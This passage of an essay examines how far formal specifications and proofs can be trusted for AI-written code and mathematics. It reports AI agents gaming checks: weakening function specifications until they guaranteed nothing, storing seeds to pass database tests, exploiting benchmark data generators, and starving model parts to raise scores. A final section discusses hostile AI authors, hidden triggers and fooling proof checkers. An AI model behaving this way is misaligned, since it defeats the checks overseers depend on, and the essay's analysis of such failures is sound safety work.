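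Bloom confirmed that Aristotle had proved something Erdős asked in 1997. But an earlier paper by Erdős and others had asked a harder version, and the proof didn't appear to apply to it. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder question in 1997 too and written it down wrongly. The formal statement also contained an unintended assumption, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the Google DeepMind collection it came from. This was harmless because Aristotle's proof didn't use the assumption. Problem 124 is therefore a mild case of a familiar failure, in which a valid proof may not answer the intended question.

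AI systems often miss what was asked when they attempt many problems at once. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running a Google DeepMind agent on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The agent wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Mathematicians could grade 200 of the answers as right or wrong. They found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the problem Erdős meant. Usually the agent had chosen the wrong meaning of a technical term because nobody had told it the website's conventions. In other cases the website, or Erdős, had stated the problem wrongly. Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification would not have helped.

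So 50 of the 63 correct answers, or 79%, solved a misread version of the problem. That figure overstates how often the agent misread problems, because most of the 700 were too hard for it and a misread problem is often much easier than the real one. The same could happen with code, since an AI system that keeps trying until a verifier accepts its work will succeed most easily where the specification has a gap.

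Formal statements can also miss what was asked. AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system, resolved nine formal statements of Erdős problems. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, these represent seven underlying problems, and the system unambiguously settled four of them. Whether it settled a fifth depends on which meaning of "density" one chooses. The other two remain open because the system settled only some parts or a variant.

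Contributors to the Formal Conjectures collection have corrected 291 unfaithful statements. In 252 of these, or 87%, the English was accurate and the mistake was made in translating it into Lean. One definition, meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. But in Lean, x + 1 also has coefficients for x², x³ and so on, all of them 0, and 0 is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials was provable.

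A later audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than they should have been. People wrote the early statements by hand and AI tools helped with most of the recent ones, so the audit doesn't measure the error rate of AI alone. Every contribution needs approval from people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics, so the audit does show how many mistakes careful reviewers can miss.

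The project finds many of its mistakes by having AI systems try to prove and disprove the statements. When people examine the successes, they mostly find faulty statements, so they now treat an unexpectedly easy proof as a warning sign. The method also suits software. Amster and colleagues mention AlphaVerus, which generates verified code and looks for a trivial program that satisfies each specification. If one exists, the specification is probably weak.

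When people have already agreed on a formal statement, a proof can settle a question quickly. In 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. *Formal Conjectures* already contained a statement of the conjecture, written before anyone had a result to defend, and a formal proof that this statement is false confirmed the counterexample.

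## Does a specification stay readable as the component grows?

The Jacobian conjecture takes only a sentence or two to state, so mathematicians could agree on a formal version of it in advance. A program with hundreds of features needs a much longer specification. Reading the specification instead of the code saves effort only while the specification is shorter or clearer than the code, and whether it stays that way depends on why the code grows.

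A specification sometimes stays the same length as the code grows. A beginner's sorting routine takes about ten lines, and those in standard libraries can run to hundreds because they switch between methods to save time. The same two-line contract covers both. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* points out that a single definition of "correct", roughly that the new program must behave like the old one, can serve every translation, optimisation or reorganisation of existing code, whatever the code is for. That definition would have covered the whole of Bun's translation into Rust, but it would not have explained what Bun does.

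New features usually lengthen both the specification and the code. A payroll program that starts to handle overtime needs a rule for it in each. Shape of Code's *specification based programming* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up this growth, because cheaper programming leads people to build programs that do more. Getting the details right also makes a specification longer. *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) followed the specifications of fifteen programs through repeated revisions. The share of checks on which specification and code agreed rose from 59% to 88%, but the specifications kept getting longer, even in the later rounds.

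A specification can also depend on concepts its readers don't know. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel for teaching. Their most general theorem covers every fact about xv6 that follows from a set of internal invariants, which they express in concurrent separation logic. This logic tracks which part of a running system owns which piece of memory. A good programmer who has never studied it can't tell what the theorem guarantees, even if the theorem is short.

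People invented separation logic and teach courses on it, but an AI system might introduce concepts of its own that nobody teaches. It would have to define them in full before a proof checker accepted them, but a long chain of unfamiliar definitions may be no easier to follow than the code. The xv6 project doesn't show whether this will happen, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich were heavily involved in designing the specifications.

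### When a specification turns into code

Many programmers doubt that a specification can be much shorter than the code. Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) argues that a document precise enough to produce a working program reliably has to turn into code, or something close to it. Its example is Symphony, an OpenAI tool for managing coding agents, whose instructions invite people to have an AI system build it from a written specification. That specification lists database fields one at a time, gives formulas for retry delays and sets out the start-up procedure as what is effectively a program. It is a sixth as long as the implementation OpenAI supplies.

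Even this much detail was not enough when Gabriella Gonzalez, who writes the blog, asked Claude Code to build Symphony in the language Haskell. The result had several bugs, and even when it ran without errors, it made no progress on a request to create an empty code repository. This was one attempt with an early-2026 model, so it is weak evidence about what AI systems can do now. The argument about length doesn't depend on the model, though, because the specification has to settle any detail whose outcome a person cares about.

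*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* replies that a specification describes a set of acceptable programs, and code is one member of that set. Suppose someone asks for a text box on a website that converts miles to kilometres. The request leaves open which web framework to use and whether a mile is 1.6 or 1.609 kilometres. If the person is happy with whatever they get, the specification was sufficient, even though it left out most details.

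These positions are compatible, as a contract that a machine can check shows. Write Q(x, y) for the condition that output y is acceptable for input x. If a machine can test this condition, then the following is already a program that meets the contract:

*go through all possible outputs y in a fixed order, and return the first for which Q(x, y) holds.*

The search succeeds whenever an acceptable output exists. For sorting, it could try every ordering of the input until it finds one in increasing order. That program is correct, but 20 items have about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings, and at a billion a second the search could take 77 years. So a checkable contract is a program, though perhaps a uselessly slow one. (This doesn't hold for requirements that no machine can test one output at a time, such as forward secrecy.) *agile specifications* quotes the computer scientist Carroll Morgan making much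 the same point, that specifications and code are all programs, but a machine can directly run only some of them.

A contract can be much shorter than practical code because it can ignore speed and leave open decisions that the code has to make. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* gives the database language SQL as an example of both. A query for all customers who owe money doesn't mention how to search the tables, and unless it specifies an order, the database may return the customers in any order. According to the article, the gap between specification and code should be widest where programmers have put the most work into performance.

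Sorting suits the proposal because nearly all the complexity of a fast sorting routine is there for speed. For a list of numbers, the two-line contract fully determines the output but is far shorter than the code. Most of the code for a user interface has little to do with speed. It records decisions that users will see, such as what each button is called and what happens after a wrong password. If the specification leaves those decisions open, the person may dislike the result, but if it settles them all, it ends up about as long as the code. *The Specification Spectrum* describes a "specification inversion", in which the formal specification of a messy real-world application is longer and harder to write than the application. It offers no measurements, but the comparison between sorting and user interfaces also suggests that specifications lose their advantage in length for such applications.

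*Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* suggests a good way for a company to tell which kind of component it has. The company should imagine that its biggest competitor can write any program that meets the specification. If that would be a disaster, the specification leaves too much open.

Some parts of an interface can still have formal specifications. Panchekha, who works on verifying web page layouts, notes that a designer who wants an attractive page makes concrete choices, such as a footer with three columns of links on the left. A computer can check those choices, though Panchekha accepts that nobody knows how to formalise "attractive" or "usable". Panchekha compares this with the software for a neutron therapy machine, where people can prove that the beam turns on and off when it should, even though they can't prove that the machine cures cancer.

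### Lengths in real verified systems

The table compares three verified systems. The IronFleet research project verified two programs that each run across several computers. One keeps copies of a service in sync, and the other stores data. The xv6 row is for a theorem about what appears on the screen when someone types certain commands.

| System | Lines of code | Lines that state what the system must do | What else the theorem depends on |
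|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet's two programs | 5,114 | 119 | About 1,300 lines of supporting definitions |
| seL4 | 8,700 | 4,900 | Models of the C language and the hardware |
| xv6 | 6,657 (kernel only) | 1,591 | About 3,000 lines on memory and devices, and 21,000 on the processor |

The statement of what a system must do ranges from about 2% to more than half the length of its code. The difference is partly in coverage. The seL4 specification describes how every operation of the kernel behaves, whereas the xv6 theorem covers a handful of commands and does not constrain the output of any others. The ratios are also rough, because the statements and the code are written in different languages. When seL4's developers translated the C code into the specification's notation, the result was three times as long as the specification.

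These systems are a favourable sample because kernels and data stores have fairly settled purposes and programmers work hard to make them fast. According to *Making Software Meaningful* (2026), people who verify code have mostly kept to low-level properties or to infrastructure such as file systems and compilers. Nobody has comparable figures for a booking site or a game.

Much of the reading in the xv6 row is about the processor rather than xv6. Ma and colleagues saw the same effect on a small scale when they checked a one-line fix against several specifications. Verification took 3.5 seconds with a specification that described only the object the fix changed. It took 19.9 seconds with one that also described the permission needed to use the object and both ways the code could finish. Verification time depended on how much of the surroundings the specification described, not on the size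 of the change.

Longer specifications also need disproportionately long proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a study of seL4 and other large projects which suggests that proof length grows with the square of statement length, so doubling the statement would quadruple the proof. Proof length mattered a great deal when people wrote the proofs. It matters less to readers now, since they don't read proofs, but proofs still take resources to produce and check.

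Experts miss things in long documents too. During the xv6 project, AI agents wrote 165,505 lines of design notes. One document recorded that the theorem about surviving crashes was vacuous because it assumed the computer restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk, instead of the disk as the crash had left it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read that document in full because it contained a long list of irrelevant details. They learned of the problem only when they asked an agent to file away the finished parts of the project and the agent replied that this part wasn't finished.

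### A short rule for a growing bank

Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, describes a small program that grew while its main guarantee stayed the same. In early 2026, Farchi, a researcher at IBM, had ChatGPT write a simulation of a bank with three customers and six accounts. A transfer moves an amount f from one account to another if the first holds enough money, and otherwise does nothing. The guarantee is an invariant:

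*total of all balances after a transfer = total of all balances before it.*

The proof is short because one balance changes by −f and the other by +f. Farchi then added transfers scheduled for a later date, and the program grew from 106 lines to 265. The invariant still held, because scheduling a transfer moves no money and carrying it out is an ordinary transfer.

This invariant is a very weak specification. A bank that ignored every transfer would satisfy it, and so would one that sent all the money to the wrong customer. The rest of Farchi's specification grew, because scheduled transfers needed a clock, a list of planned transfers and rules for carrying them out. So the study shows that one important property can stay short as a program grows, but not that a full specification can.

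The proof also didn't cover some serious mistakes. When ChatGPT translated the specification into the notation Z, its version named a customer on each side of a transfer but didn't require that customer to own the account. The contract therefore allowed a transfer out of someone else's account. Farchi caught the omission by reading the contract. The proof could not have revealed it, because such a transfer doesn't change the total.

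The published proof has another gap, because the specification doesn't rule out a transfer from an account to itself. The lemma subtracts f from the source account and adds f to the target account, and these two rules conflict if the accounts are the same. Applying only the first would make the money disappear. A proof checker would not have accepted the proof without a condition that the accounts differ, but this was a prose proof that Farchi reviewed by hand.

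ChatGPT also sometimes left out tasks or whole sections without warning when a specification was longer than a few pages. This is dangerous when nobody reads the code. Newer models may do it less often, but Farchi's method has no reliable way to detect it. Farchi did not prove that the code conforms to the specification, but ran the simulation and checked the total before and after each transfer. Those checks could all have passed even if the code for scheduled transfers had been missing. Farchi presents the work as a case study by one person, with no comparison group.

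### Certificates

Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, tried a way to help people read specifications that are too difficult or long. Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, spent five weeks directing a small group of AI agents on ordinary consumer subscriptions. The agents produced application software, a compiler, a simple system for running several tasks at once and the design of a chip with a RISC-V processor. They also wrote Lean proofs about parts of this work. No person read the proofs or wrote any of the hardware code. The project still needed a lot of supervision, and Hickey spent more than 37 hours on it in one stretch of just under five days.

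Hickey's method requires the agents to supply certificates, which restate a specification in simpler terms. Write S for the full specification and C for the certificate. Lean checks that

*the implementation meets S, and*

*S implies C.*

The implementation therefore meets C. A reader who sees only C may see a weaker claim than the one the agents proved, but never a stronger one.

For sorting, S would be the full two-line contract. One possible certificate is "if the list isn't empty, the first item of the output is the smallest item of the input". Another is "3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3", which is an ordinary test turned into a theorem. Hickey describes such tests as the most familiar kind of certificate.

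Certificates protect readers from summaries that overstate a specification. Suppose a specification requires only that the output be in order, and an AI system summarises it in English as "sorts the list". A reader might take this to mean that the output contains every item of the input, but nobody could get a certificate for that claim because it doesn't follow from the specification.

A certificate hides whatever is in S but not in C, including mistakes. If a billing specification wrongly adds tax twice, a certificate that the total is never negative would still be true and would not reveal the error. A certificate can also be trivial, since "the output is a list" follows from any sensible specification of sorting. If C covers everything the reader needs, nobody has to read S. But then C is the specification that matters, and the reader has to notice what is missing from it.

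Kaashoek and Zeldovich did something similar without calling it a certificate. From their general theorem about xv6, they derived a theorem that the file system stays consistent, even after a crash, and the theorem about what appears on the screen. Neither is stated using separation logic. Excluding the processor model, the general theorem rests on 6,660 lines of definitions, and the simpler ones rest on 4,035 and 4,627. Readers of the weaker theorems can therefore avoid the unfamiliar logic, but they have only 30 to 40% fewer lines of definitions to read.

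Lean checked only a small part of the chip, despite the title of Hickey's paper. In the design that Hickey submitted on 10 August, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), or 31.9%, came from hardware descriptions checked in Lean. In the revised final design, 12.9% of the logic cells came from such descriptions. These cells belong to three units that multiply and add numbers, with some supporting circuits. AI agents wrote the processor core directly as hardware code. Tools other than Lean checked that the descriptions matched the finished circuit. The chip does not exist yet, and the manufacturer expects to deliver it in May 2027.

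Hickey's project is good evidence that one expert can direct a large amount of verified work without reading a proof. It is much weaker evidence that certificates make specifications readable, because Hickey was the main reader and did not test whether anyone else could understand a component from its certificates.

### Building from small parts

Splitting a system into small components keeps each specification short. Hickey's later proposal, *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, gives the example of a program that receives messages and passes them on. Three teams each write a specification of a line or two, using a shared vocabulary of about ten lines:

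- Encoding a message and then decoding it gives back the original.
- The program forwards a message only if its sender has access to the topic.
- The program forwards a message only if its sender is within a rate limit, and it takes at most 32 + 2n steps for a message of length n.

An AI system would then write one fast routine that does all three jobs at once. In the example, which uses illustrative numbers, the routine takes 350 lines of code and 1,200 lines of proof, and nobody reads either. Hickey estimates that reading only specifications would cut human review by more than 90%, but has not yet measured it.

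Specifications that look fine separately may conflict. The xv6 kernel had two ways of sending text to the screen, one for programs and one for its own messages. The agents proved each correct, but each proof held only if its code had sole control of the queue of outgoing characters. When both ran at once, they could overflow the queue. The conflict appeared only when Kaashoek and Zeldovich tried to combine the proofs. Someone who read either specification on its own would probably have approved it.

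A theorem about the whole system catches this kind of conflict, and it also means people don't have to read the specifications of the parts. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* argues that if an internal specification is wrong in a way that matters, the proof of the whole system will fail. The specifications of xv6's functions, with the definitions they use, come to 85,030 lines, nearly thirteen times the length of the kernel, and would take 213 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. The theorem about the screen doesn't depend on any of them being right, because Rocq has checked the whole chain of proof.

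This works only for properties that the overall theorem covers. The xv6 theorems don't cover whether one program can learn another's secrets, for example, so a reader who cares about that can't rely on them. Nor can the reader rely on the internal specifications if nobody has read them. Early in the project, agents often changed a function's specification to make its proof easier, sometimes until the specification guaranteed nothing useful. Kaashoek and Zeldovich responded by putting specifications and proofs in separate files, to make clear to the agents which files to leave alone.

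### Reference implementations

A reference implementation, such as the slow Power function used to specify fast exponentiation, is readable mainly because it doesn't have to be fast. Programmers already know how to read code, and they can run the reference implementation on examples.

A simple version of a component saves the most reading when most of the complexity in the real code is there for speed. Before writing seL4 in C, its developers wrote a prototype in Haskell, which they also used as a detailed specification. The prototype had 5,700 lines, about two thirds as many as the C code. Designing, writing and testing it took about two person-years, and writing the C code then took about two months, so the prototype contained most of the hard decisions and was a useful document, though not a short one. A simple version of a user interface would save even less reading, because little of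 its code is there for speed.

AI agents can now build systems of this kind on a larger scale. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes how agents built programs that check the answers of other, untrusted programs. The fast checkers have 87,245 lines of Rust. The reference checkers have 21,529 lines, which the proof system Isabelle generated from formal definitions. People still have to trust those definitions, and an agent's own tests are not enough to justify that trust. In one case, the agent's tests all passed even though its definitions would have accepted a false proof.

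It is less clear whether ordinary code is a good language for specifications in general. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) compares code with TLA+, a formal language for describing how systems change over time, but leaves open whether code can match it. The paper concludes only that current AI models are most reliable at writing small functions that describe a single step from one state to the next.

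A reference implementation can also specify too much. For example, one that sorts employees by age has to put employees of the same age in some order. Requiring the fast version to give identical results makes that order compulsory. Parnas likewise made the order of the rotations compulsory.

Bugs in a reference implementation become requirements in the same way. The official model of the RISC-V processor is a reference implementation for hardware, and the xv6 proof relied on it. Processors keep tables that record which memory each program may use, and they mark an entry when a program uses the memory it covers. In the model, a processor could write the marked entry back without checking that it was still valid. If another processor had just deleted the entry, this would restore it, and a program could regain access to memory it was no longer allowed to use. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the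 bug because they could not complete a proof about these tables, and the model's developers agreed that it was real.

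## What can unread code do that its specification does not mention?

An 8-bit adder takes two whole numbers from 0 to 255 and returns the remainder after dividing their sum by 256. This specification fixes the output for all 65,536 pairs of inputs. But Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that it covers only that one property and leaves open how long the adder takes, how much power it uses, what temperatures it tolerates and what happens when part of it fails.

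Unspecified behaviour is anything a component does that its specification neither requires nor forbids. Most of it is harmless, such as a sorting routine's choice of method, but people who never read the code can't tell which of it is harmless.

Krentsel and colleagues trace unwelcome surprises to two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. The model gap is the difference between the conditions someone assumed when checking the code and the conditions in which it runs. They argue that for most systems nobody can show that either gap is closed, because studying a list of requirements or assumptions doesn't reveal what is missing from it.

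### Goals that nobody wrote down

The main theorem about lean-zip, the compression library that Claude wrote in Lean, is only that decompressing returns the original, so a program that never compresses anything would also satisfy it. The specification can't fix this by requiring every compressed version to be shorter than the original, because no lossless compressor can shorten every input. There are 2^n strings of n bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least two inputs would share a compressed version, and the decompressor could not return both.

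People want compression to shrink the files they actually have, but nobody has a formal definition of those files. A specification can limit how much any file may grow, but people have to measure how much their own files shrink, as well as speed and memory use. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how AI agents later optimised lean-zip, with Lean rechecking the proof after each change. The proof had no bearing on lean-zip's speed or memory use. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust program, though it used more memory.

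The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself. The decompressor may do anything with a damaged or malicious file, and other programs might be unable to read lean-zip's output. A proof that the library conforms to the published format would solve the second problem, but it wouldn't guarantee any compression, because the format lets a program store data uncompressed.

AI agents sometimes find such omissions while trying to improve a score. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had agents write key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. After about 12 rounds without progress, one agent's database became about six times as fast. A reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that should have looked up stored values. The benchmark computed each test value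 from the key and a small seed. The agent had worked this out, so its database stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on request. The database still passed every test because the recomputed values were correct.

In the paper's sample specification, 250 million values of 100 bytes each would take up 25 GB, but the memory limit is 8 GB. The seeds would take up only 4 GB.

Krentsel and colleagues attribute the failure to both gaps, because nobody had written that the database must keep arbitrary values and the test values were predictable. But the sample specification arguably included that requirement, since it requires a read to return the last value written. Proving this for every possible value would have ruled out the trick, because 16 bytes can't distinguish all possible 100-byte values. The case is therefore better evidence against relying on tests than against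 relying on specifications.

Two other cases do show missing goals. In one, Liu and colleagues gave an agent a memory budget of 8 GB, and it produced a database that used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of starting work. They had assumed that any reasonable design would leave some room. When they added a requirement for spare memory, the same agent left about 15% free. Krentsel and colleagues describe the other case, in which an optimiser had to balance the load between parts of an AI model. It improved its score by sending some parts no work, and a proof that it met its objective would still have been valid.

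In all of these cases, someone has to notice that a requirement is missing before it can be added to the specification. Liu and colleagues now have another AI agent read the code for shortcuts and write new tests when it finds one. A person reading the code caught the database that didn't store its data.

### Right answers that arrive too late

Code that has been proved to return only correct answers can still be very slow. In *Stop Handcrafting Your Engine! GenDB-V*, Lao and Trummer (2026) had AI agents write database engines and prove them correct. An automatic translator turned each query into a formal specification that the agents could not alter. The proofs covered correct answers, memory safety and termination, but not speed. They were still valuable, because Lao and Trummer found wrong answers in 16 of 28 query programs from an earlier AI system that relied on tests.

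The new engines also did very well on TPC-H, a standard database benchmark. In Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026), the database researcher Thomas Neumann looked at how. In one version, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its data. Customer number k is always in row k − 1 (counting from 0), so the code went straight to that row instead of searching. Order numbers follow a more complicated pattern, and the agents had found that too:

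*row = 8 × (k div 32) + (k mod 32) − 1,*

where "k div 32" is k divided by 32, rounded down. Order 33, for example, is in row 8.

The code checks that it has found the right row. If it hasn't, it switches to a slow method that compares every row of one table with every row of the other. For two tables of a million rows, that can take a trillion comparisons. So the answers are always correct and the proof is sound, but Neumann thinks deleting a single row could trigger the slow method. A company that had read only the specification would not know this.

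In a reply on Database Architects, Lao agreed that exploiting the generator's numbering was unfair and planned to stop agents from doing it. Lao added that the system is meant for one customer's known workload and could hand difficult cases to an ordinary database engine instead of using its own slow method.

Other AI-optimised programs have similar weaknesses. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AIChilles*, examined 30 programs that AI systems had repeatedly rewritten to raise a benchmark score. They searched for valid inputs on which the new program did worse than the human-written original, and found 49 distinct weaknesses:

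| What was worse than in the original | Weaknesses found |
|---|---|
| Running time | 25 |
| Memory use | 11 |
| Correctness (crashes or invalid results) | 7 |
| Quality of the solution | 6 |

Nearly three quarters of the weaknesses Zhou and colleagues found concerned time or memory, which an ordinary contract on inputs and outputs doesn't cover. One program assigned AI models to processors. For each possible assignment, the new version also checked every other processor, so with 100 processors it needed roughly 100 times as many steps as the original. Zhou and colleagues were looking for the worst cases, so their results don't show how often users would run into these weaknesses.

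Resource limits are a good defence here. A specification can include a maximum number of steps, and an operating system can stop a program that takes too much time or memory. The user still doesn't get an answer, but the failure is visible and can't slow down everything else. Zhou and colleagues also penalised programs for weaknesses during optimisation. The final programs avoided the weaknesses, but their benchmark gains shrank, and some ended up close to the human-written version.

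### Time and physics

A program's running time can also reveal a secret. Suppose a routine's specification says it must return "true" exactly when a guess matches a password. A simple implementation meets this specification by comparing the guess with the password letter by letter and stopping at the first difference, so it takes slightly longer when more of the opening letters are right. An attacker who can measure the time precisely can work out the first letter, then the second, and so on. For a password of eight lowercase letters, this takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, instead of up to 209 billion.

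De Moura gives a hypothetical example in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* An AI system rewrites a library for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and the new code passes every test. But one of its decisions depends on the bits of a secret key, so its timing leaks information about the key. De Moura says a proof would catch this at once, which is true in the example because the specification requires that no decision or memory access depend on the key. If the specification covered only inputs and outputs, the leaking library could still be proved to meet it.

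Even a specification that covers timing relies on a model of the hardware, and physical devices do things that such models leave out. In the best-known example, Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a chip whose connections can be changed by software. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), the circuit had to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one without a clock or any outside components. A program tested each candidate on the real chip and bred new candidates from the best ones, and after thousands of generations it produced a circuit that worked.

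The circuit occupied a block of 10 by 10 cells. Some cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well if someone held them at a constant value. In a digital model of the chip, these cells do nothing. The circuit depended on physical properties of the silicon that the model leaves out, and which vary slightly from chip to chip. A proof based on the digital model would not have explained why the circuit worked, or shown whether it would work on another chip.

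Software has less opportunity to exploit physical effects outside its specification, because chip makers try hard to make every processor behave like its digital description. They don't fully succeed. On some computers, a program that repeatedly reads the same rows of memory fast enough can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. The main defence is to test the assumptions about the hardware on real machines, ideally several of them and under different conditions. A simpler defence against timing effects is to hold every answer until a fixed time has passed.

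### Keeping a secret takes more than one run

Whether a component leaks a secret depends on how its behaviour would differ if the secret were different. Write O(p, s) for everything an outsider can observe when the component runs with public input p and secret s. The component has a property called noninterference if

*for every p and any two secrets s and t: O(p, s) = O(p, t).*

Under noninterference, runs that differ only in their secrets look the same from outside. If the observable behavior O includes the running time, noninterference also rules out timing leaks. Many useful programs need exceptions. For example, a login page has to reveal whether a password was right.

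An ordinary contract can't express noninterference, because it judges each run separately. Take three components that each receive one secret bit and publish one bit:

| Component | Output if the secret is 0 | Output if the secret is 1 | Leaks the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Copy | 0 | 1 | Yes |

A contract that accepts the first two components must allow both 0 and 1 as outputs for either secret, so it also allows both of Copy's runs. Any contract must therefore either accept Copy or reject a component that keeps the secret.

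Rejecting some safe components may be acceptable. "Always return 0" is an ordinary contract, and any code that meets it does not leak the secret, except perhaps through effects such as timing. Looser contracts are dangerous because they leave the implementation a choice that can depend on the secret.

When a database query doesn't ask for a particular order, the specification that Lao and Trummer use allows the rows to come back in any order. This is sensible, because requiring one order would reject many good implementations. But the order of 20 different rows can carry 61 bits of information, and a 16-digit card number needs only 54. A malicious database engine could return the right rows in an order that encodes a customer's card number, and every answer would still meet the specification.

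An engine that shuffled the rows at random would meet the same specification without revealing anything. Meyer's rule for substitutes allows someone to replace it with the malicious engine, because the new engine requires nothing more of its callers and guarantees no less. A replacement can therefore satisfy the whole contract and still lose secrecy.

Verifiers can check that a component doesn't leak secrets by treating two copies of it as a single program. The precondition is that both copies receive the same public input, and the postcondition is that they produce the same public output, even if their secrets differ. Ordinary proof tools can then check this property, called noninterference. Someone still has to specify which data is secret and what an outsider can observe, and an attacker may be able to observe something that person left out.

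### Habits that users rely on

Even unspecified behaviour that is harmless at first can cause trouble later. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once a component has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have somebody depending on it, whether or not the contract promises it. If a database has always happened to return the oldest customers first, someone will have built a report that relies on that order. A new engine that has been proven correct may still return the same rows in a different order and break the report.

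The C function memcpy copies a block of memory. Its contract requires that the source and the destination don't overlap. In 2010, a faster version in a widely used library copied the bytes of some blocks in a different order, and Adobe's Flash player started distorting sound. The player had been passing overlapping blocks all along, and the old version had happened to handle them well. By the rule that a failed precondition is the caller's fault, the bug was in the player, though its users knew only that an update had ruined their sound.

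AI-written components could make this problem more common. Human programmers usually change old code a little at a time, which preserves most of its unspecified behavior. An AI system can replace the whole implementation in an afternoon and change all of that behavior at once, and if nobody has read either version, there is no list of what changed.

Developers can deliberately vary unspecified behaviour so that nobody comes to rely on it. The Go programming language, for example, varies the order in which a program goes through the entries of a map, a table of keys and values. Developers can also run the old and new versions side by side on real requests and compare the results before switching. Krentsel and colleagues recommend doing this while showing users only the old version's answers. If the comparison reveals unspecified behaviour that users need, developers can add it to the specification.

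### Bugs at the edges of proofs

Verified systems have bugs, mostly in the parts that the proofs don't cover. The testing tool Csmith found bugs in CompCert's front end, which nobody had verified at the time, but none in its proven optimiser after what Lao and Trummer put at about six years of processor time.

Fonseca and colleagues (2017) read and tested the code of three verified distributed systems, including IronFleet. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly at the interface between verified and unverified code.

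The attack on lean-zip in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* allows a more direct comparison because it covered verified and unverified parts of the same library. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up if it learned the code was verified, then told it to look for bugs. Over 105 million test runs produced no memory errors in the library's own code. Claude found two bugs, both in code that the proofs didn't cover.

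One bug was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A 156-byte file could declare that it contained several exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The program tried to reserve that much memory without checking the declared size, and crashed. The ordinary unzip program first compares the declared size with the size of the file.

The other was in the Lean runtime, which is part of the trusted base. When a program asks for n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n to leave room for bookkeeping. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes, and the program may write far more data than they can hold.

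Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which of its properties they have proved. Each proof should come with a list of what it covers and what it assumes. The list would also show testers what to test first. In lean-zip, for example, they would have known to start with the archive reader, because no theorems covered it.

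### An author with aims of its own

Almost everything described so far could come from an author that is careless or too eager to raise a score. Krentsel and colleagues recommend treating AI-written software as possibly compromised, but say this doesn't presume malice. Some of the replies work less well against an author that wants something the users don't and tries to get it past the checks. That author might be a person, an AI system that someone has tampered with, or an AI system with goals of its own.

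Leaving less behavior unspecified helps when an author is careless, because a careless author writes code that does something unspecified only by accident, but a hostile author searches for what the specification omits, and one omission may be enough.

Hidden behaviour weakens testing more than it weakens other checks. A program could behave perfectly until it receives one particular 128-bit number, and then do something else. (Trained models can have such triggers too.) A tester who tried a million random inputs a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10^23 chance of finding the trigger. Monitoring a program in use can catch the bad behaviour, but Krentsel and colleagues warn that monitors built from the same specification may miss whatever it omits.

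Proofs hold up much better, because a proof covers every input, including the trigger, and its validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. This assumes that the author can't change the specification, which is why GenDB-V keeps its specifications out of the agents' control. It also assumes that the author can't fool the checker. Openwall (2026) describes a bogus disproof from July 2026 of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. Like the bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it exploited a bug in Lean's checker, and an independent checker also accepted it. A hostile author might look for such bugs.

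Stronger specifications only partly solve the problem, because each new requirement closes a gap that someone has thought of, and a hostile author can exploit another. Krentsel and colleagues suggest having reviewers search for programs that meet the specification but defeat its purpose. This is worth doing, but the reviewers must search at least as well as the author and must not share the author's aims.

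Permissions are more reliable because they don't require anyone to predict what the code's author will try. If everything is denied by default, a compression library can be allowed to read its input and write its output, with no access to the network or other files. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* that telling an AI agent to stay out of a system is weaker than taking away its credentials. Limits on time and memory also apply whatever the code's author intends.

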